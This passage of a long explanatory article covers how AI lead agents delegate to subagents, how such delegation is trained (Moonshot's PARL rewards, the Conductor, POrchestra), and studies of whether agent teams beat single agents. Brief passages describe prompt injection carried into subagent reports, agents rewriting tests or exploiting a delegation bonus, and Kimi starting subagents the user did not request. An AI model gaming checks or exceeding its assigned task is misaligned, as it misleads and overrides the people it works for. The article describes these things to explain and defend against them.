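A lead agent assigns roles to subagents by writing tool calls, and it can change its plan whenever one reports back. The details depend on the harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or Multi-agent, an interface that OpenAI offers to programmers who build their own applications. To follow a run from start to finish, suppose the box company now has twelve suppliers to compare.

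### Deciding to delegate

In OpenAI's interface, once a programmer switches on Multi-agent for a request, the lead agent decides whether to start subagents. OpenAI supplies standing instructions on how to use subagents, and the programmer can add a message about when to use them. OpenAI gives two sample messages. One rules out subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them. The other recommends them when parallel work "would materially improve speed or quality", and the lead agent judges what counts as a material improvement.

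OpenAI advises programmers to use several agents when the work splits into independent, bounded tasks. It recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before, when the job is short, or when agents would compete to change the same thing. For example, several agents suit looking up twelve suppliers' prices, since no lookup depends on another, but a single agent is better for using one supplier's offer to bargain with the next.

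Claude Code makes subagents available from the start. According to Anthropic, adding a phrase like "use proactively" to a subagent's description encourages Claude to delegate to it. Users can also name a subagent in their request, and Claude will usually use it but doesn't have to. If they mark the name with an @ sign, Claude has to use that subagent, though Claude still writes the task description.

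Anthropic also provides a test that measures how reliably Claude delegates to a given role across a set of realistic prompts. A fixed pipeline wouldn't need such a test, because its code shows when each step runs.

### Writing the task description

In OpenAI's interface, the lead agent starts a subagent with the *spawn_agent* action, which includes the subagent's first task. Subagents can divide their own tasks further by starting more subagents. Each agent's name shows its place in the resulting tree. The lead agent is */root*, its subagents have names like */root/researcher* and */root/reviewer*, and a subagent that the reviewer starts might be */root/reviewer/tester*.

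All of these agents share the model and tools that the programmer put in the request. The lead agent sets only the instruction and the context, out of the four parts of a subagent in *AOrchestra*. In Claude Code, Claude also picks a role, which can come with different tools or a different model. For example, a subagent in the Explore role can search and read files but not change them. Claude also tells it how thorough to be, from "quick" to "very thorough".

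If the lead agent describes tasks too briefly, subagents can interpret them differently or duplicate each other's work. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this problem in Research, a feature of Anthropic's Claude assistant. Early versions of the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's engineers changed the prompt so that the lead agent would give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

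For the box suppliers, the lead agent might set boundaries by telling each subagent to rely on its supplier's own price list and ignore the other suppliers. The lead agent also has to decide on the box size before it delegates, or the twelve subagents may return prices for boxes of different sizes.

### What a subagent can see

Most Claude Code subagents receive the project's file of general instructions, but the read-only Explore and Plan subagents skip it to keep research fast and cheap. Their task description therefore has to include any rule from the file that matters for the search, such as a folder to ignore. Anthropic suggests that users state such rules in their request to Claude.

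A subagent may also receive a list of the other named agents in the session, provided it has the tool for sending messages. The harness makes this list when the subagent starts and does not update it, so the first of twelve subagents may never receive the names of the last few.

A fork shares the lead agent's conversation, system prompt, tools and model. This helps when a short description would leave out too much, or when Claude is trying several approaches from the same starting point. It also takes less computation than the length of the shared conversation suggests, because the harness can reuse text that the model has already processed. But a fork also inherits everything irrelevant in the conversation, which removes one of the usual reasons to delegate.

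Subagents with separate context windows can still share files. A Claude Code subagent starts in the same folder as the lead agent, so if it edits a file, another subagent may read the edited version without knowing why it changed. To prevent this, a user can give a subagent its own copy of the project, and Claude can ask for a copy when it starts a fork, but the changes must later be combined. Sharing files matters more in programming than in the supplier comparison, where the subagents only read.

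### Waiting, messages and follow-up tasks

After the lead agent has started its subagents, it can do some work itself, wait for a report or change what a subagent is doing. OpenAI provides six actions for managing a group of agents:

| Action | What it does | Possible use in the supplier comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *spawn_agent* | Creates a subagent and gives it a first task | Look up the seventh supplier |
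| *send_message* | Leaves a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn | Mention that prices should exclude tax |
| *followup_task* | Gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes its turn | Ask for a missing delivery time |
| *wait_agent* | Waits for an update to arrive in the caller's mailbox | Pause until the next report |
| *interrupt_agent* | Stops an agent's current turn but keeps its context | Stop work on a supplier that has closed |
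| *list_agents* | Returns the tree of agents, their status and their latest tasks | Check which lookups are still running |

OpenAI's servers carry out these six actions, but the programmer's application has to run any tools the programmer defined. As a result, a lead agent that waits at the wrong time can block the whole run. With an ordinary web request, OpenAI's response ends only when every active agent has finished or paused for a result from the application. The application then runs all the outstanding tool calls and sends the results in a new request. If the lead agent is waiting for a subagent that needs one of those results, the response can't end, so the application can't send the result. In one of its samples, OpenAI therefore tells the lead agent to start its subagents and end its turn without waiting. A persistent connection avoids the problem because the application can return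 each result as soon as it is ready.

Whether a lead agent can wait for its subagents depends on the settings. In an interactive Claude Code session with the default settings, subagents run in the background and Claude can't wait for them. The harness delivers each report as a notification in a later turn, and the user can keep working with Claude in the meantime. When a programmer runs Claude Code from a script, Claude can also choose to wait.

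If a subagent's report on a supplier contains a price but no delivery time, the lead agent can start a new subagent or resume the old one. Resuming is often better because the old subagent still has its earlier searches, results and reasoning, whereas a new one would have to find the supplier's price list again. In Claude Code, Claude resumes a finished subagent by sending it a message, except for Explore and Plan subagents, which run only once.

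Subagents with the messaging tool can do the same. In an interactive session, if the subagent for the seventh supplier resumes the one for the eighth, the new report goes to the seventh supplier's subagent, not to the lead agent. Which agent reports to which can therefore change during the run without the lead agent doing anything.

### Merging the reports

The lead agent reads the subagents' reports and writes an answer, as it would if it had found the information itself. None of OpenAI's six actions merges the reports, so the lead agent has to notice that two suppliers quote prices per hundred boxes and the others per thousand, decide whether to convert the figures or ask again, and choose what to leave out.

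A programmer can specify in advance how to divide the work and merge the results. In one sample from OpenAI, the programmer instructs the lead agent to use three agents to review a code change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The lead agent must then reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings and rank the results by priority. In another sample, the lead agent looks up one of two proposals itself so that it can check the final comparison against information it obtained directly.

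A supplier's web page might contain text addressed to an AI system, and a subagent could copy this text into its report. Before Claude reads each subagent's report, the Claude Code harness labels it as the subagent's words, which carry no authority from the user. The harness also adds a warning line if the text imitates certain system messages or mentions permission settings, but it does not remove anything, so Claude still has to interpret the report correctly.

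A report can also be incomplete. If a server error ends a subagent's work early, the harness sends Claude a failure notice and any usable text the subagent had already written. Claude can try again later, or write a comparison of eleven suppliers and mention the gap.

### Twelve lookups

Suppose that planning the comparison takes 5 steps, each of the twelve lookups takes 8, and merging the reports takes another 5. A step is one pass through the agent loop. If a single agent does everything, the run takes

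5 + (12 × 8) + 5 = 106 steps in sequence.

With all twelve lookups running at once, it takes 5 + 8 + 5 = 18. With three at a time, which is OpenAI's default limit, the lookups need four rounds and the run takes 5 + (4 × 8) + 5 = 42. More generally, with *k* lookups at a time, the length is

*T*(*k*) = 10 + 8⌈12/*k*⌉,

where the half-brackets mean that the result is rounded up. Increasing *k* doesn't always help. Six at a time and eleven at a time both take 26 steps, because both need two rounds.

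The total work is 106 steps in every case, though in practice it tends to be higher with subagents, because the lead agent has to write twelve task descriptions and each subagent has to read its own instructions. Planning and merging stay sequential, so even if the lookups took no time, the run would still take 10 steps and be at most 10.6 times as fast as a single agent. Gwern's limit on processes that include a human step follows from the same arithmetic.

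The figures also assume that the lookups are equally long and independent. If one supplier's prices are so hard to find that the lookup takes 20 steps, running all twelve at once takes 30 steps instead of 18, and eleven subagents are idle for most of that time. A lead agent that can act on reports as they arrive might start comparing the other suppliers while it waits. If each lookup depended on the previous one, the run would take at least 106 steps however many subagents the lead agent started.

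### A lead researcher

In the 2025 version of Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent plans the work and saves the plan outside its context window in case the conversation grows too long. It then starts subagents on different parts of the question. Each subagent searches the web, evaluates what it finds, searches again if necessary and returns its findings. The lead agent decides whether the findings are sufficient or whether to start more subagents. Once it has a report, a separate citation agent matches the claims to their sources.

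The engineers fixed this sequence and the three roles. They also put rules of thumb in the lead researcher's prompt, such as one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Guided by those rules, the model chose the number of subagents. It also chose the subtopics, wrote the task descriptions, and decided when to stop.

The lead researcher also had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish before it could continue. With twelve lookups in batches of three, one lookup of 20 steps would have delayed every later batch and lengthened the run from 42 to 54 steps. The engineers accepted such delays because waiting for each batch made coordination simpler.

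### Planners and workers

In a tree with only one lead agent, that agent has to read every report and eventually reaches its limits. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses a deeper tree for very large programming tasks. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the two kinds of agent in this tree. Planners split a goal into pieces and delegate them, and a piece that is still too big gets divided again. Workers carry out the smallest pieces. Because planners never write the code, their context windows don't fill up with details. Workers never plan, so each can use its whole context window for one narrow task.

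Lin suspects that this efficient use of context helps the swarm more than working in parallel does. A single agent on a large project has to keep track of the overall goal, its current position and the details all at once, which may explain why such agents stray from the task. Cursor did not test this explanation separately.

In its main experiment, Cursor had swarms rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Hundreds of agents can work on the same code at once in such a project, so Cursor added ways for them to coordinate without going through the top planner:

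- Agents record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference to the relevant document. If planners have contradicted each other, another agent reconciles the documents.
- When two agents change the same file in incompatible ways, a neutral agent combines the changes.
- A worker can flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks further changes to it until an outside agent has split it up.
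- The agents maintain a folder of advice called the Field Guide, and the harness shows its index to every new agent. Cursor limits its length but leaves the contents to the agents.

People at Cursor defined the planner and worker roles, chose a model for each and built the coordination system. They also instructed planners to make design decisions themselves and never to let two branches of the tree decide the same question. The planners decided how to divide the task, how many workers to use and what shape the tree would take.

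These instructions and tools can have a large effect on how a model divides its work, even when they don't specify the divisions. Lin compares an older version of the harness with the newer one, using the same model, Grok 4.5, for both roles. Under the old harness, the swarm had split its code into 54 packages, including three for SQL, before Cursor paused the run. Under the new one, it settled on nine packages early and never added another. Cursor had changed many things at once, so the comparison does not show which changes mattered.

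### Teams with a shared message board

In a simple tree, one subagent's discovery reaches another only if the lead agent passes it on. Suppose the subagent for the third supplier finds a trade association's website with current price lists for all twelve. The website could save the other eleven subagents a lot of searching, but only if the lead agent tells them about it.

Letting every agent write to every other one solves this problem, but the number of connections grows quickly. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, whereas a shared message board needs only one connection per agent. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a guide to a command in the company's Antigravity coding environment, describes a team of named agents that split up a task and coordinate on such a board, while a verifier checks their work. A board can still give agents too much to read. If each of twelve agents posts one note and reads all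 the others, that makes 132 reads in total, and most of the notes may be irrelevant to the agents reading them.

Google provides the board and the verifier, and the agents divide the task and decide what to post. A related command, */teamwork*, emphasizes checking more. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains that several agents try solutions in parallel while automatic checkers determine which work. These checkers can be software tests, simulators or programs that verify mathematical proofs. Each agent receives only the files and tools for its part of the task.

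The Rewrite pattern in */teamwork*, which is for moving large programs to a new form, also restricts the order of the work. Agents can start on a module only after the modules it depends on compile, and they have to pass the program's original tests without changing them. According to KIberblick, these rules are meant to stop agents from replacing a missing module with a placeholder or rewriting the tests until they pass. People therefore decide what counts as success and part of the order, but the agents still have to find a solution.

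### Orchestration written as code

In all of these arrangements, an agent normally starts subagents by writing a separate call for each one, then reads what they return. A model can instead write a program that starts them. With Claude Code's workflows, Claude could write a loop that starts one subagent for each name on a list of suppliers, and the loop would be the same length for twelve suppliers or twelve hundred. The program can also help merge the results, for example by sorting the suppliers by price, which ordinary code does more reliably than a language model.

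Zhang, Kraska and Khattab apply the same idea to very long inputs in *Recursive Language Models* (2025). Their system stores the input text as a variable in a Python environment instead of putting it in the model's context window. It gives the model the question and some basic facts about the text, such as its length. The model then writes code to look at a few passages, search for keywords or cut the text into pieces. The code can also call a language model on any piece and store the answer in another variable for later use. Only what the code prints enters the model's context window, and the harness shortens long printouts.

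For example, the box company might have thousands of pages of old contracts and want to know which suppliers ever changed their prices without notice. The model could search for every mention of price changes, copy out the surrounding paragraphs, and ask another model about each one, without reading most of the pages itself.

The main experiments by Zhang and colleagues had only one layer of models below the first, although the name suggests many. Each model in that layer only answered a question about some text, without tools or a loop, so it was not a subagent in the sense used here. Zhang and colleagues chose which model answered these calls and provided the environment and the function for making them. The first model decided how to split the text, which pieces to examine, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

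When a model starts subagents through code, it also makes its choices earlier. A lead agent that writes one call after another can reconsider before each new subagent, but a program follows rules the model has already written. If Claude writes a workflow that starts a second subagent whenever a supplier's price looks unusually low, it does not know how many subagents will run, because nobody has looked up the prices yet.

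## How are models trained to delegate?

Anthropic's engineers got their lead research agent to start a sensible number of subagents by writing rules of thumb into its prompt. A model can also learn this through reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earned higher scores more likely. If the model has a tool for starting subagents, those choices include whether to delegate.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 this way. Its 2026 technical report on Kimi K2.5 calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL.

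### Why only the lead agent learns

In Moonshot's published set-up, the lead agent can search, browse and run code. It also has one tool that creates a subagent from a name and a system prompt, and another that gives an existing subagent a task. There is no list of roles to choose from, so the lead agent has to write each one.

Training changes only the lead agent. The subagents run on saved earlier versions of the model, and the training process treats their reports as outside information, like the text of a web page.

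One reason is the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of telling which decisions caused a result. Suppose a model sends twelve subagents to look up the prices of one box supplier each, then names the wrong firm as the cheapest because one subagent misread a price list. The low score doesn't show which of the thirteen agents made the mistake. Training all of them on that score would penalize the eleven subagents that did their lookups well. After a correct answer, it could reward a careless subagent whose mistake happened not to affect the result.

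With frozen subagents, the whole score counts for or against the lead agent's decisions. This is still imprecise, because the lead agent is penalized for the misread price list even if it described the task perfectly. But the lead agent can learn to allow for such mistakes, for example by having another subagent check the lowest price.

Freezing the subagents also makes training more stable. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page, compares the lead agent to a football coach and argues that training only the coach avoids the chaos of every player changing tactics at once. However, the subagents don't get better at their own part, such as writing reports that are easy to merge. To save computation, Moonshot started with small models as subagents and moved to larger ones later.

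### Three rewards

For a task *x* and a solution *y*, the lead agent's reward is

*r*<sub>PARL</sub>(*x*, *y*) = λ₁ · *r*<sub>parallel</sub> + λ₂ · *r*<sub>finish</sub> + *r*<sub>perf</sub>(*x*, *y*).

The last term, *r*<sub>perf</sub>, measures the quality of the solution. Rewarding this term alone can lead to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the lead agent does everything itself although it could delegate. A model that has never managed subagents will probably manage them badly, so its solo attempts score better at first. Training then makes delegation rarer, and the model never gets enough practice to do it well.

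To prevent this, *r*<sub>parallel</sub> rewards the lead agent for starting subagents. Training compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a hard task, delegates in two of them, and fails every time. With *r*<sub>perf</sub> alone, all four attempts score 0, so the model learns nothing. If delegating adds 0.2, the average is 0.1. The two attempts with subagents are 0.1 above it and the other two are 0.1 below, so the model will delegate more often, even though delegating hasn't yet helped it complete the task.

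A bonus for starting subagents is easy to exploit. The lead agent could start dozens of them without dividing the task in any useful way, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The remaining term, *r*<sub>finish</sub>, therefore rewards the lead agent when subagents complete their subtasks. This discourages it from assigning impossible or meaningless work, but may not be enough by itself, because a lead agent could presumably earn both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks.

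Moonshot deals with this by reducing the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. By the end, the lead agent gains from starting subagents only if they improve the result or help it finish within its limits.

The technical report does not give the values of the weights or results from training without the bonuses, so it is hard to tell how much each bonus contributes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, also notes that Moonshot has not published the full algorithm, which makes the work hard to reproduce.

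### Critical steps

Moonshot limits how long each attempt can take, but it does not count every step. It divides a run into *T* stages. In each stage *t*, the lead agent takes *S*<sub>main</sub> steps, usually just one, either to use a tool itself or to start a group of subagents. The *i*-th subagent in the group then takes *S*<sub>sub,*i*</sub> steps. Only the slowest subagent in each group counts:

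CriticalSteps = ∑<sub>*t*=1…*T*</sub> ( *S*<sub>main</sub><sup>(*t*)</sup> + max<sub>*i*</sub> *S*<sub>sub,*i*</sub><sup>(*t*)</sup> ).

In the comparison of twelve suppliers, planning took 5 steps, each lookup 8 and merging 5. If the last planning step is the one that starts the subagents, the measure gives these results:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
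| Lead agent does every lookup | 5 + (12 × 8) + 5 | 106 | 106 |
| Twelve subagents at once | 4 + (1 + 8) + 5 | 18 | 106 |
| Four groups of three | 4 + 4 × (1 + 8) + 5 | 45 | 109 |
| One subagent after another | 4 + 12 × (1 + 8) + 5 | 117 | 117 |
| Two subagents on each lookup, all at once | 4 + (1 + 8) + 5 | 18 | 202 |

Groups of three take 45 steps here, three more than in the earlier calculation, because the lead agent now uses a step to start each group. Delegating the lookups one after another is slower than if the lead agent does them all itself.

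With a limit of 50 critical steps, a single agent would run out before it had looked up half the suppliers, while groups of three would finish. The measure also favors an even division of work. If one of twelve simultaneous lookups takes 20 steps, splitting that lookup into two simultaneous halves of 10 steps each cuts the run from 30 critical steps to 20.

Counting critical steps does not discourage waste, however. Assigning two subagents to every supplier nearly doubles the work but leaves the count at 18. Moonshot correctly argues that excessive subtasks bring little benefit under this measure, but it doesn't penalize them either, even though a company has to pay for the extra tokens.

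### Tasks that favor delegation

Moonshot also wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. Some required a wide search across many independent sources, and others a deep search with several lines of reasoning that come together late. Others involved analyzing long documents or downloading many files. None of the prompts included an instruction to work in parallel.

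As training went on, the lead agent solved more of the tasks and ran more subagents in parallel. The bonus for starting subagents was shrinking during this time, so delegation was probably worthwhile on these tasks even without the bonus.

The model may have got the idea of working in parallel from a tool description, though. In the published set-up, the description of the tool for assigning tasks includes the advice "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible, to maximize performance". If the model saw the same description in training, it learned when and how to follow this advice, which is harder than it sounds but easier than discovering the strategy alone.

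### What the swarm gained

Moonshot used three benchmarks to compare Kimi K2.5 as a single agent with the same model as the lead agent of a swarm. In BrowseComp, the agent must find facts that take many steps to locate. In WideSearch, it must compile long lists of items, and the score (item-F1) combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the agent found. The third benchmark is Moonshot's own.

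| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp came from avoiding context overflow, which a much cruder method can also do. The single agent in this comparison failed every task that overflowed its context window. When Moonshot let it discard its history at a certain length and continue, it scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm.

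The swarm still reached its score in fewer critical steps than this method. Moonshot AI's help page lists a reduction of about 40%, but its accuracy figures for BrowseComp (15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm) do not match those in the technical report. The large gain on the in-house benchmark is less surprising, since Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

The time savings were measured on WideSearch, where the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that baseline. According to Moonshot's launch note for Kimi K2.5, the savings are in critical steps, which translate into at most a 4.5-fold saving in actual time. The note also reports an 80% cut in running time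 in internal tests, equivalent to a fivefold speedup.

Outside researchers found in *SwarmBench* that running more subagents doesn't always save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer but had at least as large a speedup, measured as the time the same work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Subagents that wait for each other or repeat each other's work raise the average number running at once without increasing the speedup much.

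### Larger swarms

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents and make 1,500 tool calls in one task. K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 tool calls. *Agent Swarm*, a newer Moonshot help page, gives the same limits for the version that runs on Kimi K3.

A run that reached both of the newer limits would average about 13 tool calls per subagent, so many of the subtasks would have to be small. Moonshot's example is a request for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, which is easy to divide into subtasks. According to the help page for K2.6, a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

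The higher limits do not show whether the newer models delegate better. The survey of orchestration traces uses the K2.6 figures as evidence of what Moonshot deployed, and only K2.5 as evidence about training.

### A small model that writes the whole plan

Moonshot trained a very large model to direct copies of itself. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small model, the Conductor, to direct other models, most of them much more capable. The Conductor has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models.

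The Conductor writes its plan as three lists of equal length: the subtasks, the worker for each subtask, and the earlier answers each worker is given. For a programming problem, it assigned model 2 to develop an algorithm and model 0 to write the code. Model 2 was given no earlier answers, and model 0 was given model 2's.

To check a clause in a supplier's contract, for example, the Conductor could have two workers interpret it separately and give both answers to a third. If the second worker saw the first one's answer, it might just agree. Each worker only answers the prompt for its step, so a worker is closer to a single model call than to a subagent with its own loop.

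The Conductor's reward is simpler than Moonshot's. A plan that the harness cannot read earns 0, a readable plan with a wrong final answer earns 0.5, and a correct answer earns 1. Nielsen and colleagues did not need a bonus for delegation, because the Conductor cannot answer by itself. They trained it for 200 rounds on 960 problems from mathematics, programming and general reasoning, with at most five steps per plan.

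Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but rarely assigned a worker to check the results. Later it used some workers as planners, asked them to share their reasoning, and added steps to verify and improve answers. Training did not explicitly reward any of these behaviors, but the Conductor's prompt contained detailed instructions and sample plans, which may have supplied some of the ideas.

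Across seven benchmarks, the Conductor averaged 77.3%, against 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker. It beat every worker on each benchmark, though sometimes only slightly. Using the best worker for each benchmark would have averaged 75.8%, so the Conductor's planning added about 1.5 points beyond that, with up to five calls per question.

The Conductor writes its whole plan before any worker starts, so it normally can't adjust the plan to the workers' results. Nielsen and colleagues changed this by letting it name itself as a worker. It then receives its earlier plan and the latest answer, and either writes a new plan or returns the answer to the user. A fixed limit on these calls prevents endless loops. The researchers also had to push the model to use this option by forcing it to call itself once in half of the examples during extra training.

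*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a lead agent that works in rounds. In each round, it calls several tools or subagents in parallel, compares their results, and decides what to do next.

### Subagents that ask for changes

Even a lead agent that works in rounds may notice a problem late. Suppose the seventh supplier shows its prices only to registered customers, and the subagent has no tool for logging in. The subagent might spend its remaining steps on searches that can't succeed, and the lead agent would find out only when the subagent reports back.

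*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets subagents pause and ask for help. The subagent reports its progress, requests a change and gives evidence that it is needed, such as an error message. It can ask for a different goal, more context, other tools or a larger budget, or it can propose to stop. The lead agent then revises the assignment or ends it. If the subagent continues, it keeps all the work it has already done.

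The researchers work out how much delay this can avoid. Suppose a subagent runs for at least *H*<sub>min</sub> steps, the lead agent can intervene only afterwards, and a problem is equally likely to arise at any point. The probability that help arrives within *δ* steps of the problem is then at most

min{1, *δ* / *H*<sub>min</sub>}.

If subagents run for at least 40 steps and help is useful only within 4 steps, at most 10% of problems get help in time. When the researchers randomly removed tools during runs, subagents that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. Regular check-ins by the lead agent worked less well. Frequent checks helped when the task's requirements changed, but they interrupted the subagents and could lower overall success.

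Feng and colleagues tested their system, POrchestra, with Gemini 3 Flash as the lead agent and three different models as subagents. The gains were largest on GAIA2, a benchmark where the situation changes while the agent works, for instance when somebody replies to an email. POrchestra solved 7 to 11 percentage points more tasks there than the best competitor. On SWE-Bench, where the software to be fixed stays the same, it led by one point each time.

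The subagents' requests also help with credit assignment. After each message, the same model that is in training as the lead agent judges whether an earlier decision by the lead agent caused the problem. If the task description was ambiguous, it probably did. If the user changed the requirements halfway through, it did not. When the lead agent was at fault, the model writes a hint about what it should have done. The researchers then give the model the original situation again, once with the hint and once without, and train it to choose without the hint as it would with it. The complete training objective is

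*L* = ℓ<sub>RWR</sub> + λ · ℓ<sub>OPD</sub>.

Training minimizes *L*. The term ℓ<sub>RWR</sub> makes the decisions in successful runs more likely, and ℓ<sub>OPD</sub> measures how much the model's choices without the hint differ from its choices with it. As in Moonshot's method, only the lead agent learns.

With a small 9-billion-parameter model as the lead agent, POrchestra solved 29.7% of the GAIA2 tasks before any training, the same as AOrchestra with that model. Training the model to imitate expert runs raised this to 43.8%. Rewards for the final result raised it to 46.1%, and adding the hints raised it to 49.2%. On GAIA2, the option of revising subagents therefore did not help the small model until it had learned to use it. Leaving out the hints lowered scores most in two GAIA2 categories, Adaptability (tasks with changing requirements) and Time, by 7.8 and 7.9 points respectively.

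### What the designers set and what the models learned

In early systems such as MetaGPT and AgentVerse, people defined the roles and the way agents worked together. Later developers left more to the lead agent and guided it through its prompt, as Anthropic did with its rules about numbers of subagents. Training now shapes many of the same decisions:

| System | Set by the designers | Learned by the lead agent |
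|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Tools for starting subagents, rewards, step limits, training tasks | When to delegate, to how many subagents, in which roles |
| Conductor | Format of the plan, pool of workers, maximum length, reward | How to split a problem, which worker does what, who sees which answers, when to check |
| POrchestra | Message format, permitted requests, expert examples, training objective | How to write assignments and respond to requests |

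Prompts still affect delegation after training. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, a user gave Kimi K2.5 a folder of 32 videos, with 24 hours of computer gameplay in total, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The model started one subagent per video. Its written reasoning refers to an instruction file with a rule to use parallel subagents for any video of 25 megabytes or more. Later it started nine more subagents to cut short clips for the page, which the user had not asked for.

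The designers had much more influence over whether the model delegates than over which subagents it creates. Moonshot deliberately trained it to delegate by rewarding the lead agent for starting subagents and giving it tasks too big for one agent. But the reward formula does not include roles, so the lead agent chooses a role such as handling import duties without anyone at Moonshot having specified it.

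## Does fan-out add agency, or only computation?

On a deflationary reading, subagents are just another way to use more tokens on a request, like reasoning for longer or making several attempts and keeping the best one. Nobody would say that a model doing either of those had built an organization, so a lead agent that invents roles and assigns work may resemble a manager with a staff only superficially. If this reading is right, a model that starts five subagents to compare box suppliers has assembled nothing important, and runtime spawning doesn't count against the deliberate-assembly view.

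Experiments can test this reading, because it predicts that a team will do no better than a single agent, or a set of agents that never communicate, with the same number of tokens. Repeated attempts are a stronger rival than they may seem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

An agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, without any teamwork, although somebody still has to recognize the right answer.

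### How much of the gain comes from extra tokens?

Supporters and skeptics of subagents can both cite Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*. On the company's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided up the work and the team found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

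The team also used far more tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes a figure of about four times for a single agent, so a team typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Anthropic's engineers credited most of the benefit of such teams to using more tokens on a problem. In their analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

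That correlation is good evidence that tokens matter, but it does not show that a single agent with four times the tokens would have done as well. On the board-member task, such an agent might have filled its context window first. The choice of model also matters. The Decoder reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance by more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

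### A team or more reasoning effort?

A developer can often spend extra money on either a team of agents or a setting that makes one agent reason for longer. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares these options on 50 web applications that agents had to build from written specifications. Other agents then tested each application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed. A lead agent could run up to five subagents at once, and the subagents could not start their own.

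| Model and reasoning effort | Score: single agent | Score: team | Cost per app: single agent | Cost per app: team | Median minutes: single agent | Median minutes: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
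| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

Only Sol's gain at medium effort, from 77.6% to 84.9%, was statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 2.3 to 12.4 points). Vals AI ran each setup only once.

Raising Sol's effort to the maximum improved its score more than adding a team did, but it cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took three times as long. Vals AI did not test a single agent at the team's price of $3.07, but a straight line between Sol's two single-agent results gives about 83.5% at that price, close to the team's 84.9%. This crude estimate suggests that spending the same money on extra reasoning might have worked roughly as well, which fits well with the view that fan-out adds only computation. Neither option significantly improved Opus's score, perhaps because it already scored over 90% alone at medium effort.

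Much of the extra spending went on rereading old context rather than on new reasoning, because the harness resends each subagent's context with every call. At max effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens (text the model had already processed) per application, compared with 17 million for the lead agent and 55 million for a single agent. A team can therefore use several times as many tokens as a single agent without doing several times as much reasoning.

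Vals AI told both lead agents to split the work into independent parts, delegate each part, and then combine and check the results. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well models judge when to delegate, and a lead agent that was free to choose might have built the simpler applications by itself. The models still chose how to organize the work. Sol divided each application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes. Opus usually wrote a description of how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves, which is why its teams were slower than its single agents.

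### What happens with equal budgets?

Large gains for teams of agents are easy to find, but they have little bearing on the view that fan-out adds only computation unless the team and the single agent could use the same amount of computation. *WebSwarm* (2026) reports one such gain for a system that delegates recursively, which scored 17.5 percentage points higher than a single agent with the same model on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web.

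Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win on equal terms. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C* and passes on. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

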